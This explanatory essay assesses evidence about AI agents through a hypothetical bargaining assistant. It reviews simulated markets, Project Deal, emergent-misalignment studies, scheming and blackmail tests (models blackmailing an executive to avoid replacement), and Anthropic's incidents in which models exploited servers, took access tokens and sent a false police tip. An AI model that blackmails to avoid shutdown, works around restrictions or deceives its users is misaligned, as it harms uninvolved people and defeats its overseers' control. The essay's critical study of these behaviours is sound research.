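- **Could anyone build it?** Nordmann quotes a complaint by the logician Alasdair Urquhart about philosophers' fondness for magical creatures and implausible machines. Such examples can seem powerful until we ask what resources the machine would need, because an object can exist "in the purely mathematical sense" without being something anyone could construct. Nordmann draws a similar line between what the laws of nature permit and what people can make.

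Simple arithmetic supports Urquhart's point. In theory, an unbeatable negotiator could look up the best reply to every message a seller could send. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^20, or 10^80, possible strings of 20 words, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. We can describe this negotiator and prove things about it, but no developer will ever build one. An argument that relies on a bargaining assistant playing perfectly against every seller needs another explanation of how the assistant does so.

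## Experimenting on present systems as stand-ins

Thought experiments can suggest that an assistant might split a purchase to avoid asking for approval, or obey a cancellation slowly when it is close to a deal. Only a test can show whether it would, and nobody can test an assistant of 2028 yet. Researchers therefore test a stand-in, an existing system that resembles the future assistant in the ways that matter to the question. Every stand-in also differs from the assistant, and a result applies to the assistant only if those differences didn't cause it.

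### Four kinds of stand-in

In the early 1980s, John Gould and colleagues at IBM wanted to know whether people would dictate letters to a computer, although no computer of the time could transcribe ordinary speech. They had people dictate while a typist in another room put the words on a screen, and they varied the simulated system's vocabulary to imitate better and worse machines. Designers call this use of a hidden human operator the Wizard of Oz method.

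A developer could use the method to learn whether sellers dislike haggling with software. A professional negotiator would write to some sellers under the label "AI assistant" and to others under an ordinary name, and the developer would count how many in each group stopped replying. Today's models can write such messages, so the method is now most useful for studying abilities they lack, such as reliably spotting a cracked frame in a photograph. It shows how people would treat a very capable assistant, but not what mistakes the assistant would make, because any mistakes come from the person playing it. The method also misleads the sellers, so the developer owes them an explanation afterwards.

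The other common stand-ins use real software. In a simulated environment, agents deal with invented customers and shops. A prototype is an early version that real people use. A model organism is an AI model that researchers have deliberately given a feared trait, much as biologists breed mice prone to a disease.

| Stand-in | What it shares with the future assistant | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
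| Hidden person | The reactions of users and sellers | The software's errors, speed and numbers |
| Simulated environment | Many agents dealing with one another | Real goods, and people who adapt |
| Prototype | Real users and real belongings | Later abilities, and usually a typical public |
| Model organism | The trait that developers fear | The way the trait would arise in practice |

### A market with invented customers

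*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft Research built to study what happens when agents represent both buyers and sellers. The larger version has 100 synthetic customers and 300 synthetic businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. One customer wants a plate of crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music. Her assistant searches for restaurants, questions their agents, receives offers and pays.

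The researchers score each purchase by the customer's utility:

U = V × F − P

Here V is what the order is worth to her, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase includes everything she asked for and 0 otherwise. They set V at twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, V is $22. An assistant that finds them for $10 with music and outdoor seating gains her $12, while one that pays $9 at a restaurant without music loses her $9.

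In the ideal condition, the researchers gave each assistant the three businesses that best matched the request, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest total utility the market allowed. In the realistic condition, the assistants had to write their own search queries and read the results in pages of ten. The leading commercial models did worse than in the ideal condition, though still better than choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, regardless of seating or music. So these models could question businesses and compare answers quite well, but they lost much of their advantage when they first had to find the right businesses.

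When the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, customers' total utility fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 4% with GPT-4o. Most models contacted only a handful of businesses no matter how many they saw. The researchers suspect that poorly matched businesses filled the assistants' working text with irrelevant conversation and made their offers early.

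Assistants usually took the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the kind of business, they chose it between 60% and 100% of the time, and they rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, but it was only about 4.5 times in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 hired the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13%. They warn that businesses in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving what they sell.

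Taking the first offer loses the buyer money only if a later one is better, so the choice rates alone don't show how much buyers would lose. The rates do show that the assistants hardly compared offers, which a seller could exploit. A developer could test a simple remedy in the same simulation, such as holding all offers for an hour before the assistant sees any.

Some businesses in the simulation also lied in their descriptions or included text written to look like instructions to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to the manipulative business. An average result for AI agents would therefore describe none of these models well.

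The market's main limitation is that nothing in it learns. A restaurant that loses every sale doesn't lower its prices or reply faster the next day, and customers never stop using a bad assistant. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest repeated trading as an extension. Without it, the simulation can reveal a weakness in the assistants but not how far sellers would go to exploit it.

### A market with real belongings

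In Project Deal, AI agents traded real belongings of Anthropic employees. The 186 deals that people honoured came from one of four parallel markets. Claude interviewed each of the 69 participants for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. Each participant's agent then received the same instructions in all four markets. In two markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Participants learned which market was real, and how the markets differed, only after completing a survey.

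Random assignment is important here because, if participants had chosen their own models, those who picked the stronger one might also have owned better things or cared more about price, and the researchers could not have separated those effects from the model's. The parallel markets also let them compare prices for the same item. The cowboy agent paid $65 for a folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku.

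Across all 782 deals in the four markets, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are substantial, since the median price was $12. In the mixed markets, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each. If the effect on buyers carried over unchanged to the specified assistant, a user who bought ten things a month would pay about $24.50 a month more with the weaker model, or nearly $300 a year. The researchers point out that the price differences could be exaggerated, since they cover only completed deals and Opus may have been better at picking promising ones.

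People with the worse agent seemed not to mind. In the survey, people rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. But unfairness in opposite directions cancels out in these averages. If the two ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, a weak agent could overpay for a lamp and sell a chair for too little, and its deals would still average about 4.

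Anthropic also asked people to rank the four sets of deals their agents had made. For 28 of them, the agent had run on Opus in one mixed market and on Haiku in the other. Seventeen ranked the Opus set higher and 11 the Haiku set. That looks like a modest preference for Opus, and a sign test shows how easily it could arise by chance. Suppose the model made no difference, so that each person was as likely to prefer one set as the other. The chance that 17 or more of the 28 would prefer Opus is

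P(X ≥ 17) = [C(28,17) + C(28,18) + … + C(28,28)] / 2^28 = 46,295,513 / 268,435,456 ≈ 0.172

where C(28,k) is the number of ways of choosing k people from 28. An equally large lead for Haiku would have been just as surprising, so the test doubles this to 0.345. People with no real preference would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in three.

People may still have been able to tell the difference. With 28 people, the test reaches significance at the usual 5% level only if at least 20 agree. If 70% of all users would prefer the stronger model's deals, a group of 28 would reach 20 only about half the time. The result is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%, which includes both indifference and a clear preference.

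Preferring a set of deals is also different from noticing a bad agent. Someone who wanted the lamp might rank the set that included it first despite overpaying by a few dollars. But participants saw all four results side by side, while a customer of a real service would see only one, so a bad agent should be harder to notice outside the experiment. Researchers could test this directly by telling people that half of them had a weaker agent, showing each person only their own deals, and asking them to guess which agent they had. If people guessed correctly 60% of the time, a test with about 200 people would detect that they did better than chance four times out of five.

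Until someone runs that test, the price gap is well established within Project Deal, and the claim that users fail to notice it is plausible but weakly supported. The prototype also ran under favorable conditions. The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that made the agents, their employer provided the money, and sellers would see their buyers at the office afterwards. Even so, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, a mistake that an analysis of prices would not have caught.

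### What people ask for when they delegate

Having an assistant may also change what people are willing to have done on their behalf. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues studied this in experiments published in Nature in 2025. Participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number, so they could make more money by lying. Some people reported the number themselves. Others left the reporting to a machine, which they controlled by writing a rule for each possible roll, choosing example data for it to learn from, or setting a dial between accuracy and profit.

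About 95% of people were honest when they reported the roll themselves, but fewer than one in five were when they used the dial. People requested more cheating when they didn't have to say exactly what the machine should do. The researchers also had people give instructions in ordinary language, either to another person or to a language model. Requests to the models weren't always more dishonest than requests to other people, but the models were far more likely to obey a fully dishonest instruction. Explicitly prohibiting cheating in the model's instructions reduced it but usually didn't eliminate it.

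A bargaining assistant might well have a setting that runs from "friendly" to "drive a hard bargain". A user could choose the hardest setting, never ask for a lie, and benefit from many. The experiment is a good stand-in for that user because it isolates the vagueness of the instruction. It is a poorer stand-in for the seller, because a die-roll task has no opposing party, and many people accept some bluffing about price but no convention makes it acceptable to misreport a die. So the one-in-five figure probably wouldn't transfer, but the direction of the effect might. A developer could check by giving half its test users a dial and asking the other half plainly, "May the assistant tell sellers things that aren't true?"

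### Training that spreads further than intended

The best-known finding from model organisms is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave far outside that task. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning a model (training it further) on insecure code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that other researchers then produced the effect with training material on medicine, finance and extreme sports.

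This would matter to a developer who fine-tuned an assistant on transcripts of successful haggling. Many of those transcripts would contain lies to sellers. If dishonesty spread in the same way, the assistant might start lying to its own user about what it had paid.

Later work makes it hard to say how likely that is. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein, who trained 12 downloadable models. They found misalignment consistently across repeated training runs in only 2 of them, and mostly in the largest sizes. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 8 downloadable models and 13 training datasets, and finds no clear relationship between model size and misalignment.

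Small details of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but the effect came largely from a difference in response length. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that a model with a low overall rate of misalignment can still have changed a great deal in one respect. It also found that deception increased more consistently than other bad behaviour. All the models became less coherent, so some of their strange answers may reflect damage more than bad values.

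The published rates give a developer reason to run its own test, but they can't replace it. The developer could make three versions of its assistant: one trained on haggling transcripts that include lies, one trained on honest transcripts with similar prices and message lengths, and one with no further training. If only the first misreported purchases to its user, the lies would be the likely cause. If only the first two did, the problem would come from training on haggling at all, and removing the lies from the transcripts wouldn't fix it.

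### Models with conflicting goals

Other experiments leave the model as it is and put it in a situation where its goal conflicts with what people want. In one test from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a model managed email at a fictional company and learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. The rates for leading models from four other companies ranged from 79% to 96%.

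These figures don't show that an assistant will blackmail its user 96% of the time, or even once, because the researchers wrote the story so that blackmail was nearly the only way for the model to achieve its goal. In a variant where the model had to say whether it thought the situation was real, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 55% of the time when it said yes and under 7% when it said it was in a test. The model may behave worse when it believes the stakes are real, or the stories that seemed real to it may have differed in other ways. We can't tell which from the percentages alone.

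Researchers now distinguish more carefully between tests of capability, which is what a model can do if told to, and tests of propensity, which is how often it tries without being told. They could test the bargaining assistant's capability by telling it to lie about the user's finances, and its propensity by telling it only to buy a bicycle cheaply and then counting its lies. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) criticises the field because its tests often demonstrate capability but are read as evidence of propensity, though it still describes the observed behaviour as a genuine concern.

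*SchemeArena* (2026) is designed around this distinction. It varies parts of each scenario separately, measures what agents do without guidance and then with it, and checks whether bad reasoning leads to bad actions. A developer could do the same with a bargaining scenario, changing only the user's deadline or only the seller's rudeness to see which makes the model lie more. The models that *SchemeArena* tested, such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were more than a year old when it appeared, so even a well-designed test's results soon describe superseded systems.

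### Lessons from a chimpanzee

In the 1970s several researchers believed they had taught apes to use sign language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would interpret for chimpanzees in the wild. Terrace then recorded and counted everything Nim signed. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs, mostly repeated requests for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

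Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare this episode with research on scheming, which they define as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They all work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and they take the risk seriously. They argue that much of the evidence is too weak to support strong claims in either direction.

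They first object to anecdotes, such as the story of GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA. People who retell it seldom mention that a researcher had suggested hiring the human worker and operated the browser, or that the full transcript isn't public. A single success like this may be as misleading as "water bird", because readers don't know how many attempts produced nothing interesting.

Many studies also lack control conditions. Suppose researchers tell a model to finish its sums no matter what and also to shut down, and it sometimes keeps working. This might be resistance to shutdown, or it might be what any system does with contradictory instructions. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same kind of conflict in a harmless setting, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert while giving it information that another is better. If it wavers just as often over desserts, the shutdown result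 is weak evidence of self-preservation. They also criticise a study of cheating at chess. They accept that the model o3 was cheating when it tried to rewrite the board, which it did in 74% of games, but the study's definition of a "hack" also covered unexpected moves that could simply have been bad play.

For the bargaining assistant, a control would show whether a commission makes it less loyal. Suppose a developer runs 200 simulated negotiations in which the assistant's instructions mention that the company earns a fee on each sale, and the assistant accepts a price that is plainly too high in 24 of them (12%). Suppose it also does so in 18 of 200 negotiations (9%) in which the instructions don't mention a fee. Chance alone would often produce a gap of about 3 percentage points in samples of this size, and most of the overpaying would be ordinary bad bargaining.

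Finally, they object to words such as "pretending" and "willing", which suggest that a model has settled beliefs and desires. They argue that a language model can play many characters, and that playing a gangster on stage doesn't make an actor likely to commit crimes at home.

A researcher who worked on four of the criticised studies agreed with most of this, particularly the points about controls in studies of propensity. He argued, however, that single examples are enough for some purposes. If a developer claims that its model always follows its rules, one clear violation refutes the claim without a control group. He also objected to the suggestion that the blackmail paper acknowledged the test's artificiality only in an appendix, since the paper prominently described it as a stress test.

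He rejected the complaint about language. If a model plays characters that have something like beliefs and desires, then describing those beliefs and desires is a good way to describe the model's behaviour. The character that matters most is the assistant that users normally meet. Deception in particular is hard to define without saying what the deceiver believes.

Both sides have a point, and they disagree less than it seems. Words like "wants" are useful as long as they predict something. If an assistant that "wants a low price" lies to sellers of bicycles, it should also lie to sellers of lamps, and should stop when lying no longer lowers the price. An analyst can test both predictions, and if they fail, the word is a poor guide to what the assistant will do next, whatever may be going on inside it. The single-example defence also has a limit. One lie shows that a rule against lying isn't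 perfectly effective, but a developer deciding whether to release an assistant needs to know whether it lies in one negotiation in ten or one in a million.

### What a model says and what it does

The easiest way to learn what an assistant would do is to ask it. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed the situation in a simulation to find out why.

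They took the model's own summary of its work so far and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real, unrelated person. Then they either let the model continue its task or asked it about the target and the limits of the test. As the evidence accumulated, Mythos 5 more often answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's limits. When it continued the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause harm.

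Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training a model to behave well may work better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, though they couldn't confirm this without details of the training. The gap also depended on the question, and only three models showed a clear one when asked simply whether the person was real.

Their finding weakens any reassurance based on a model's answers, including GPT-4o's refusal of Thorstad's cancer task. A developer could ask its bargaining assistant whether it would falsely tell a seller that its user can't afford more than $55. A "no" would show only that the assistant recognises the statement as a lie. To find out whether it would tell that lie, the developer should put it in a negotiation it is about to lose and read what it writes.

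Models increasingly recognise tests, which makes it harder to learn from watching them. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation so often that they couldn't trust the results. They also think that Claude Opus 5.5, the one model that didn't attack, may have behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated. Good behaviour is weaker evidence in those cases, since a model that thinks it is being tested may not behave the same way with an ordinary customer.

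### From the stand-in to the bargaining assistant

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting that produced it. It is easier to judge for one result at a time than for a whole experiment, because the same experiment may be a good guide to some questions but not others.

An analyst can begin by asking what caused the result and whether the future assistant will meet the same cause. In Magentic Marketplace, businesses' agents reply within moments and the assistant takes the first acceptable offer. In the specified service, the assistant trades second-hand goods with private individuals. Some sellers will have assistants that reply instantly, while others will check their messages after work. Taking the first acceptable offer could steer buyers towards sellers who use assistants, even when someone who replies later has a better bicycle. The same cause is present,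 but its effect would be different, so the analyst shouldn't apply the simulation's 10 to 30-fold figure to this service.

The other party in Project Deal was a colleague, whereas in the specified market it is a stranger who may be dishonest and will probably never meet the buyer again. We therefore can't estimate from Project Deal how often an assistant will pay for a bicycle that doesn't exist. The simulated market is more informative about that because some of its businesses tried to deceive the assistants, but the researchers wrote those deceptions, and real fraudsters will invent others.

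Some results describe a difference between two models, and these may still apply after both models are retired. By 2028 nobody will use Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, but some people will still have better assistants than others. The specification has to describe where that difference would arise. If every subscriber has the same assistant, no subscriber gains at another's expense by having a better model, and the gaps that matter are between this service, its rivals, and people who negotiate for themselves. Project Deal measured one such gap, $2.68 between a company's largest and smallest models, and there is no reason to expect the others to be the same size.

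The number of trials also affects how reassuring a result is. If an assistant lies in none of 300 test negotiations, the developer can be 95% confident only that it lies in fewer than about 1% of negotiations of that kind, since an assistant that lied in 1% of them would get through 300 without a lie about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). Over a million such negotiations a month, it could still lie in up to about 10,000. A hidden person playing the assistant could never complete enough conversations to lower that 1% limit, but a simulation could, provided the assistant behaved there as it would elsewhere.

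Duration limits all these experiments. Project Deal lasted a week, and the agents in Magentic Marketplace didn't learn. The most serious worry about bluffing is that sellers will gradually stop believing buyers, which can't show up in a week or among sellers that don't learn.

The developer could test that worry with a prototype by assigning the assistant's policy by town. If it instead gave a bluffing assistant to a random half of its users in one city and an honest one to the rest, sellers would meet both, grow suspicious of both, and offer the honest assistants worse prices too. The two groups would end up looking alike, and the developer might conclude that bluffing does no harm. It would learn more by choosing 40 similar towns, giving every user in 20 of them the honest assistant and every user in the other 20 the bluffing one, and following asking prices for a year. Sellers would have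 to know about the experiment, which might itself make them more suspicious. If only 5% of buyers in each town used the service, the developer would still learn little about a market in which half of them did, so it would need to offer the service free in some towns to raise the share.

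## Observing assistants already in use

Anthropic decided who took part in Project Deal, how much money each agent had and when the trading stopped. People who use an assistant at home or at work decide these things for themselves, and they often use it for something its makers didn't plan. They also bear the consequences of its mistakes, which could make them more careful than volunteers in an experiment, or they could become inattentive after months without trouble. Evidence from ordinary use can help show which of these happens.

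Companies' usage logs cover huge numbers of people but seldom show what they felt or intended. Researchers learn more about that from surveys and interviews. Incident reports describe occasions when something went wrong. In user trials, researchers give people different versions of an assistant or different tasks, which makes it easier to separate causes, but these trials usually involve fewer people and run for less time.

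### How much freedom people give their agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users to approve each action unless they turned on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does before it stops or someone stops it), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from checking every action to intervening when something looks wrong.

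The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted under 25 minutes in early October 2025 and over 45 minutes by January 2026. Turn length didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks existing models could already work more independently than their users allowed. A forecaster who knows only an agent's time horizon would therefore overestimate how long people leave it alone.

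The increase in automatic approval doesn't prove that individual users became more trusting, because people who disliked the agent or wanted to check everything it did may have left long before their 750th session. The analysis covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. Researchers would have to follow the same people from their first session to their 750th to separate the two explanations.

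Anthropic also sampled 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved. About 8,000 actions (0.8%) looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether an agent that ordered a financial trade was using real money or running a simulation.

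Logs also can't show whether a person who approved an action had read the request. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of Claude's plans. The 97% is hard to interpret because most of the requests were probably harmless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

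The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Its other main comparison is weaker because users chose their own approval mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

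The bargaining assistant asks before any purchase over $100, and its user will probably say yes almost every time. With the user's prior consent, the developer could occasionally insert an obviously bad offer, such as a $250 bicycle with no photographs, and cancel the purchase if the user approved it. Someone who gets three requests a month may stay more alert than a programmer who gets fifty in an afternoon, so the developer shouldn't assume the 5% figure applies. Since plans have a higher rejection rate, the developer could also test whether users notice more when they review a whole shopping plan at once.

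### Attachment and unplanned uses

Replika's makers sell it as a companion chatbot, while OpenAI presents ChatGPT mainly as a tool for tasks. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 101 heavy users of each and interviewed 30 people. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some confided in ChatGPT about their feelings. In the interviews, people described deep attachments to chatbots that they insisted had no real human qualities. Earlier research cited in the paper found that about a fifth of ChatGPT users treated it as a social and emotional companion.

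Manoli and colleagues recruited people who had used one of the chatbots for more than three hours a week for at least a month. They found them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and through social media groups for each chatbot's users. The study therefore left out people who had tried a companion and given it up, perhaps because it upset them. It shows that people become attached even to an assistant that nobody designed for companionship, but not how often this happens. Because it didn't follow people over time, it also can't show whether heavy use makes people lonelier or lonely people use chatbots more.

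Some people now build AI companions that can act without a prompt. In *A Life of Its Own* (2026), Feng, Xiao and Shen examined the code of 12 public projects and interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. Nine described their agents as romantic partners, and the relationships had lasted from three months to two years. The software typically runs the language model on a timer, and the model then decides whether to write a note about its day, revise its record of the user or send her a message. Ordinary assistants use the same mechanisms to keep track of tasks.

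The women knew how this worked because they had set up the timers themselves, but they still felt that the agent had chosen to write to them. So explaining to users how a system works may do little to prevent attachment. In some of the projects, code stops the agent from contacting someone who has asked for silence. Others have only a written instruction, which the model may fail to follow. Feng and colleagues read the code without running it, and recruited people whose public posts already described a lasting relationship. Their study can't show how many users become dependent, but designers can use it to decide where to look for problems.

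The bargaining assistant would also have reasons to message its user first, for example when a seller lowers a price. If the user asks it to stop suggesting bargains, the developer should enforce that in code. Dependence on it would probably differ from the attachments above. For example, people might spend more than they intended or become unwilling to haggle for themselves. The developer could test for this by giving the assistant to a random half of 1,000 volunteers for six months, then withdrawing it for a month and comparing how the two groups shop. The developer would need to keep surveying people who stopped using the assistant partway through, because it might have served them worst.

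### Anthropic's review of actions on real websites

On 23 July 2026 Anthropic began reading transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and stopped the tests the same day. Across 141,006 test runs, it found three incidents in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. On 9 October it reported more unintended actions, from other evaluations and from its employees' use of Claude.

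Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several incidents. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the server and used it to run the calculations there. Another model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but submitted the real one when the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings of a local government's property map and used them to get data normally available only for a fee.

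In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and sent a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was making up sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam.

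Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* quotes the company as saying the cases had "minimal real-world impact", and reports that US officials now require AI companies to notify affected parties. Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It is also changing how it trains its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The company describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't finish a task.

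The report's evidence on persistence is the most useful part for someone studying a bargaining assistant. If a payment fails, such an assistant might look for another way to pay. The report is good evidence that this kind of behaviour occurs outside staged tests, but it doesn't show how often customers would see it.

To turn incidents into a rate, an analyst needs to know how many times they could have happened. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has an AI-written summary that includes the three breaches but not the number of tests. Anthropic's figure of 141,006 runs gives a rate of about one incident in 47,000. But the total number of runs may be the wrong number to divide by, because the breaches could only have happened in test environments that were mistakenly connected to the internet.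 If only a tenth of the runs were connected, the rate among those would be about one in 4,700.

Incident counts also depend on how thoroughly a company searches for incidents. Anthropic searched its own records and published what it found, so it appears worse than a company that never reads its transcripts. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* cites an expert who suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that they haven't detected or disclosed. The comparison would be fairer if an outside auditor read a random sample of sessions at each company, and each company agreed beforehand to publish the result.

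### Character.AI: allegations and findings

Character.AI lets people create and talk with chatbots that imitate celebrities or fictional characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026) reports the lawsuit's claims that he felt he had fallen in love with one of the chatbots and that the company didn't alert his parent or offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Garcia also alleged that the chatbot encouraged him to take his own life, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Other families sued over self-harm and sexualised conversations, and several states also made accusations.

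These are allegations. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, and the court dismissed hers without deciding what had caused her son's death. Levine (2026) notes in *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* that the settlements include no admission of wrongdoing and that the claims in the remaining cases are unproven. In October, F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, drawing on Reuters, reported that the settlements were still neither final nor paid.

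Character.AI's own decisions are easier to establish. Fortune (2026) reports that in October 2025 the company announced a ban on open-ended conversations for users under 18. It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming legal expenses and the high price of computing power and AI talent. According to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*, it had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The bankruptcy therefore doesn't show whether the chatbots were safe, and neither do the settlements. On 2 December the company announced that a new firm, Smirks and Pangs, had won an auction for the app. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* adds that a judge still has to approve the sale.

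Even the number of people exposed to Character.AI is uncertain. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports that state attorneys general told the court there are more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to people who gave an age under 18. But one person can have two accounts, and children can lie about their age. Infobae reports 12 million monthly users worldwide, while the Los Angeles Times reports more than 20 million. Any rate of harm per user would be at least two-thirds higher if calculated from the smaller figure.

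We can't tell from the number of lawsuits how many children the chatbots harmed. Among millions of teenagers, some would have died by suicide even if the chatbots had no effect, and some parents whose children were harmed may never have seen the conversations. A researcher would need to compare users with similar teenagers who didn't use the service, accounting for how each group was doing beforehand. The conversations would be valuable evidence, but they are extremely private and are now part of a bankruptcy sale. The buyer won't receive the accounts or data of users under 18. The states have asked the court to exclude the most sensitive adult records too, which is a sensible protection for users but could make that evidence harder for researchers to get.

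A developer can avoid some of this by deciding before release which records to keep, how long to keep them, and which outside researchers may study them with users' consent. For the bargaining assistant, the essential records are the offers, the messages to sellers and the complaints. Sellers never signed up for the service, so the developer would need to give them a way to complain too.

### Early users and later ones

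Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample of customers' agents. Programmers are used to tools that fail, can often undo an error and know roughly what an agent is doing. Someone using an agent to sell a late parent's furniture may have none of these advantages. Behaviour may also change as new people arrive. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests the larger and more varied group of users as one possible reason.

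The first customers for a bargaining assistant will probably be people who enjoy a bargain and read its messages to see how it is doing. Later customers may include many who hate haggling and never want to think about it. Other people will also adapt to the assistant. Fraudsters have little reason to write listings that fool assistants while hardly any buyers have one, so a low rate of fraud in the first year would be weak evidence about the rate in the third year.

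### No serious harm in 10,000 sessions

Suppose a developer gives the bargaining assistant to real customers and finds no serious harm in the first 10,000 sessions. The reasoning is the same as for the 300 test negotiations without a lie. If p is the chance of serious harm in each session, the chance of seeing none in n independent sessions is

(1 − p)^n

To find the largest p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, we set that expression equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

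p ≈ 3/n

If a test of 10,000 sessions turns up no serious harms, the statistical rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of harm at about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. If the service grew to 10 million sessions a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 serious harms a day. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but 10,000 sessions aren't enough to show that. To bring the limit down to one harm a day, the developer would need 30 million sessions without any, which is three days of use at full scale and far more than a test before release could provide.

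The calculation also assumes that someone would notice every harm. If the developer learns of only one harm in ten, the same clean record is compatible with a rate of 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 harms a day. Delay has a similar effect. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip in its own records, so a clean record for the past two months may only mean that nobody has looked yet.

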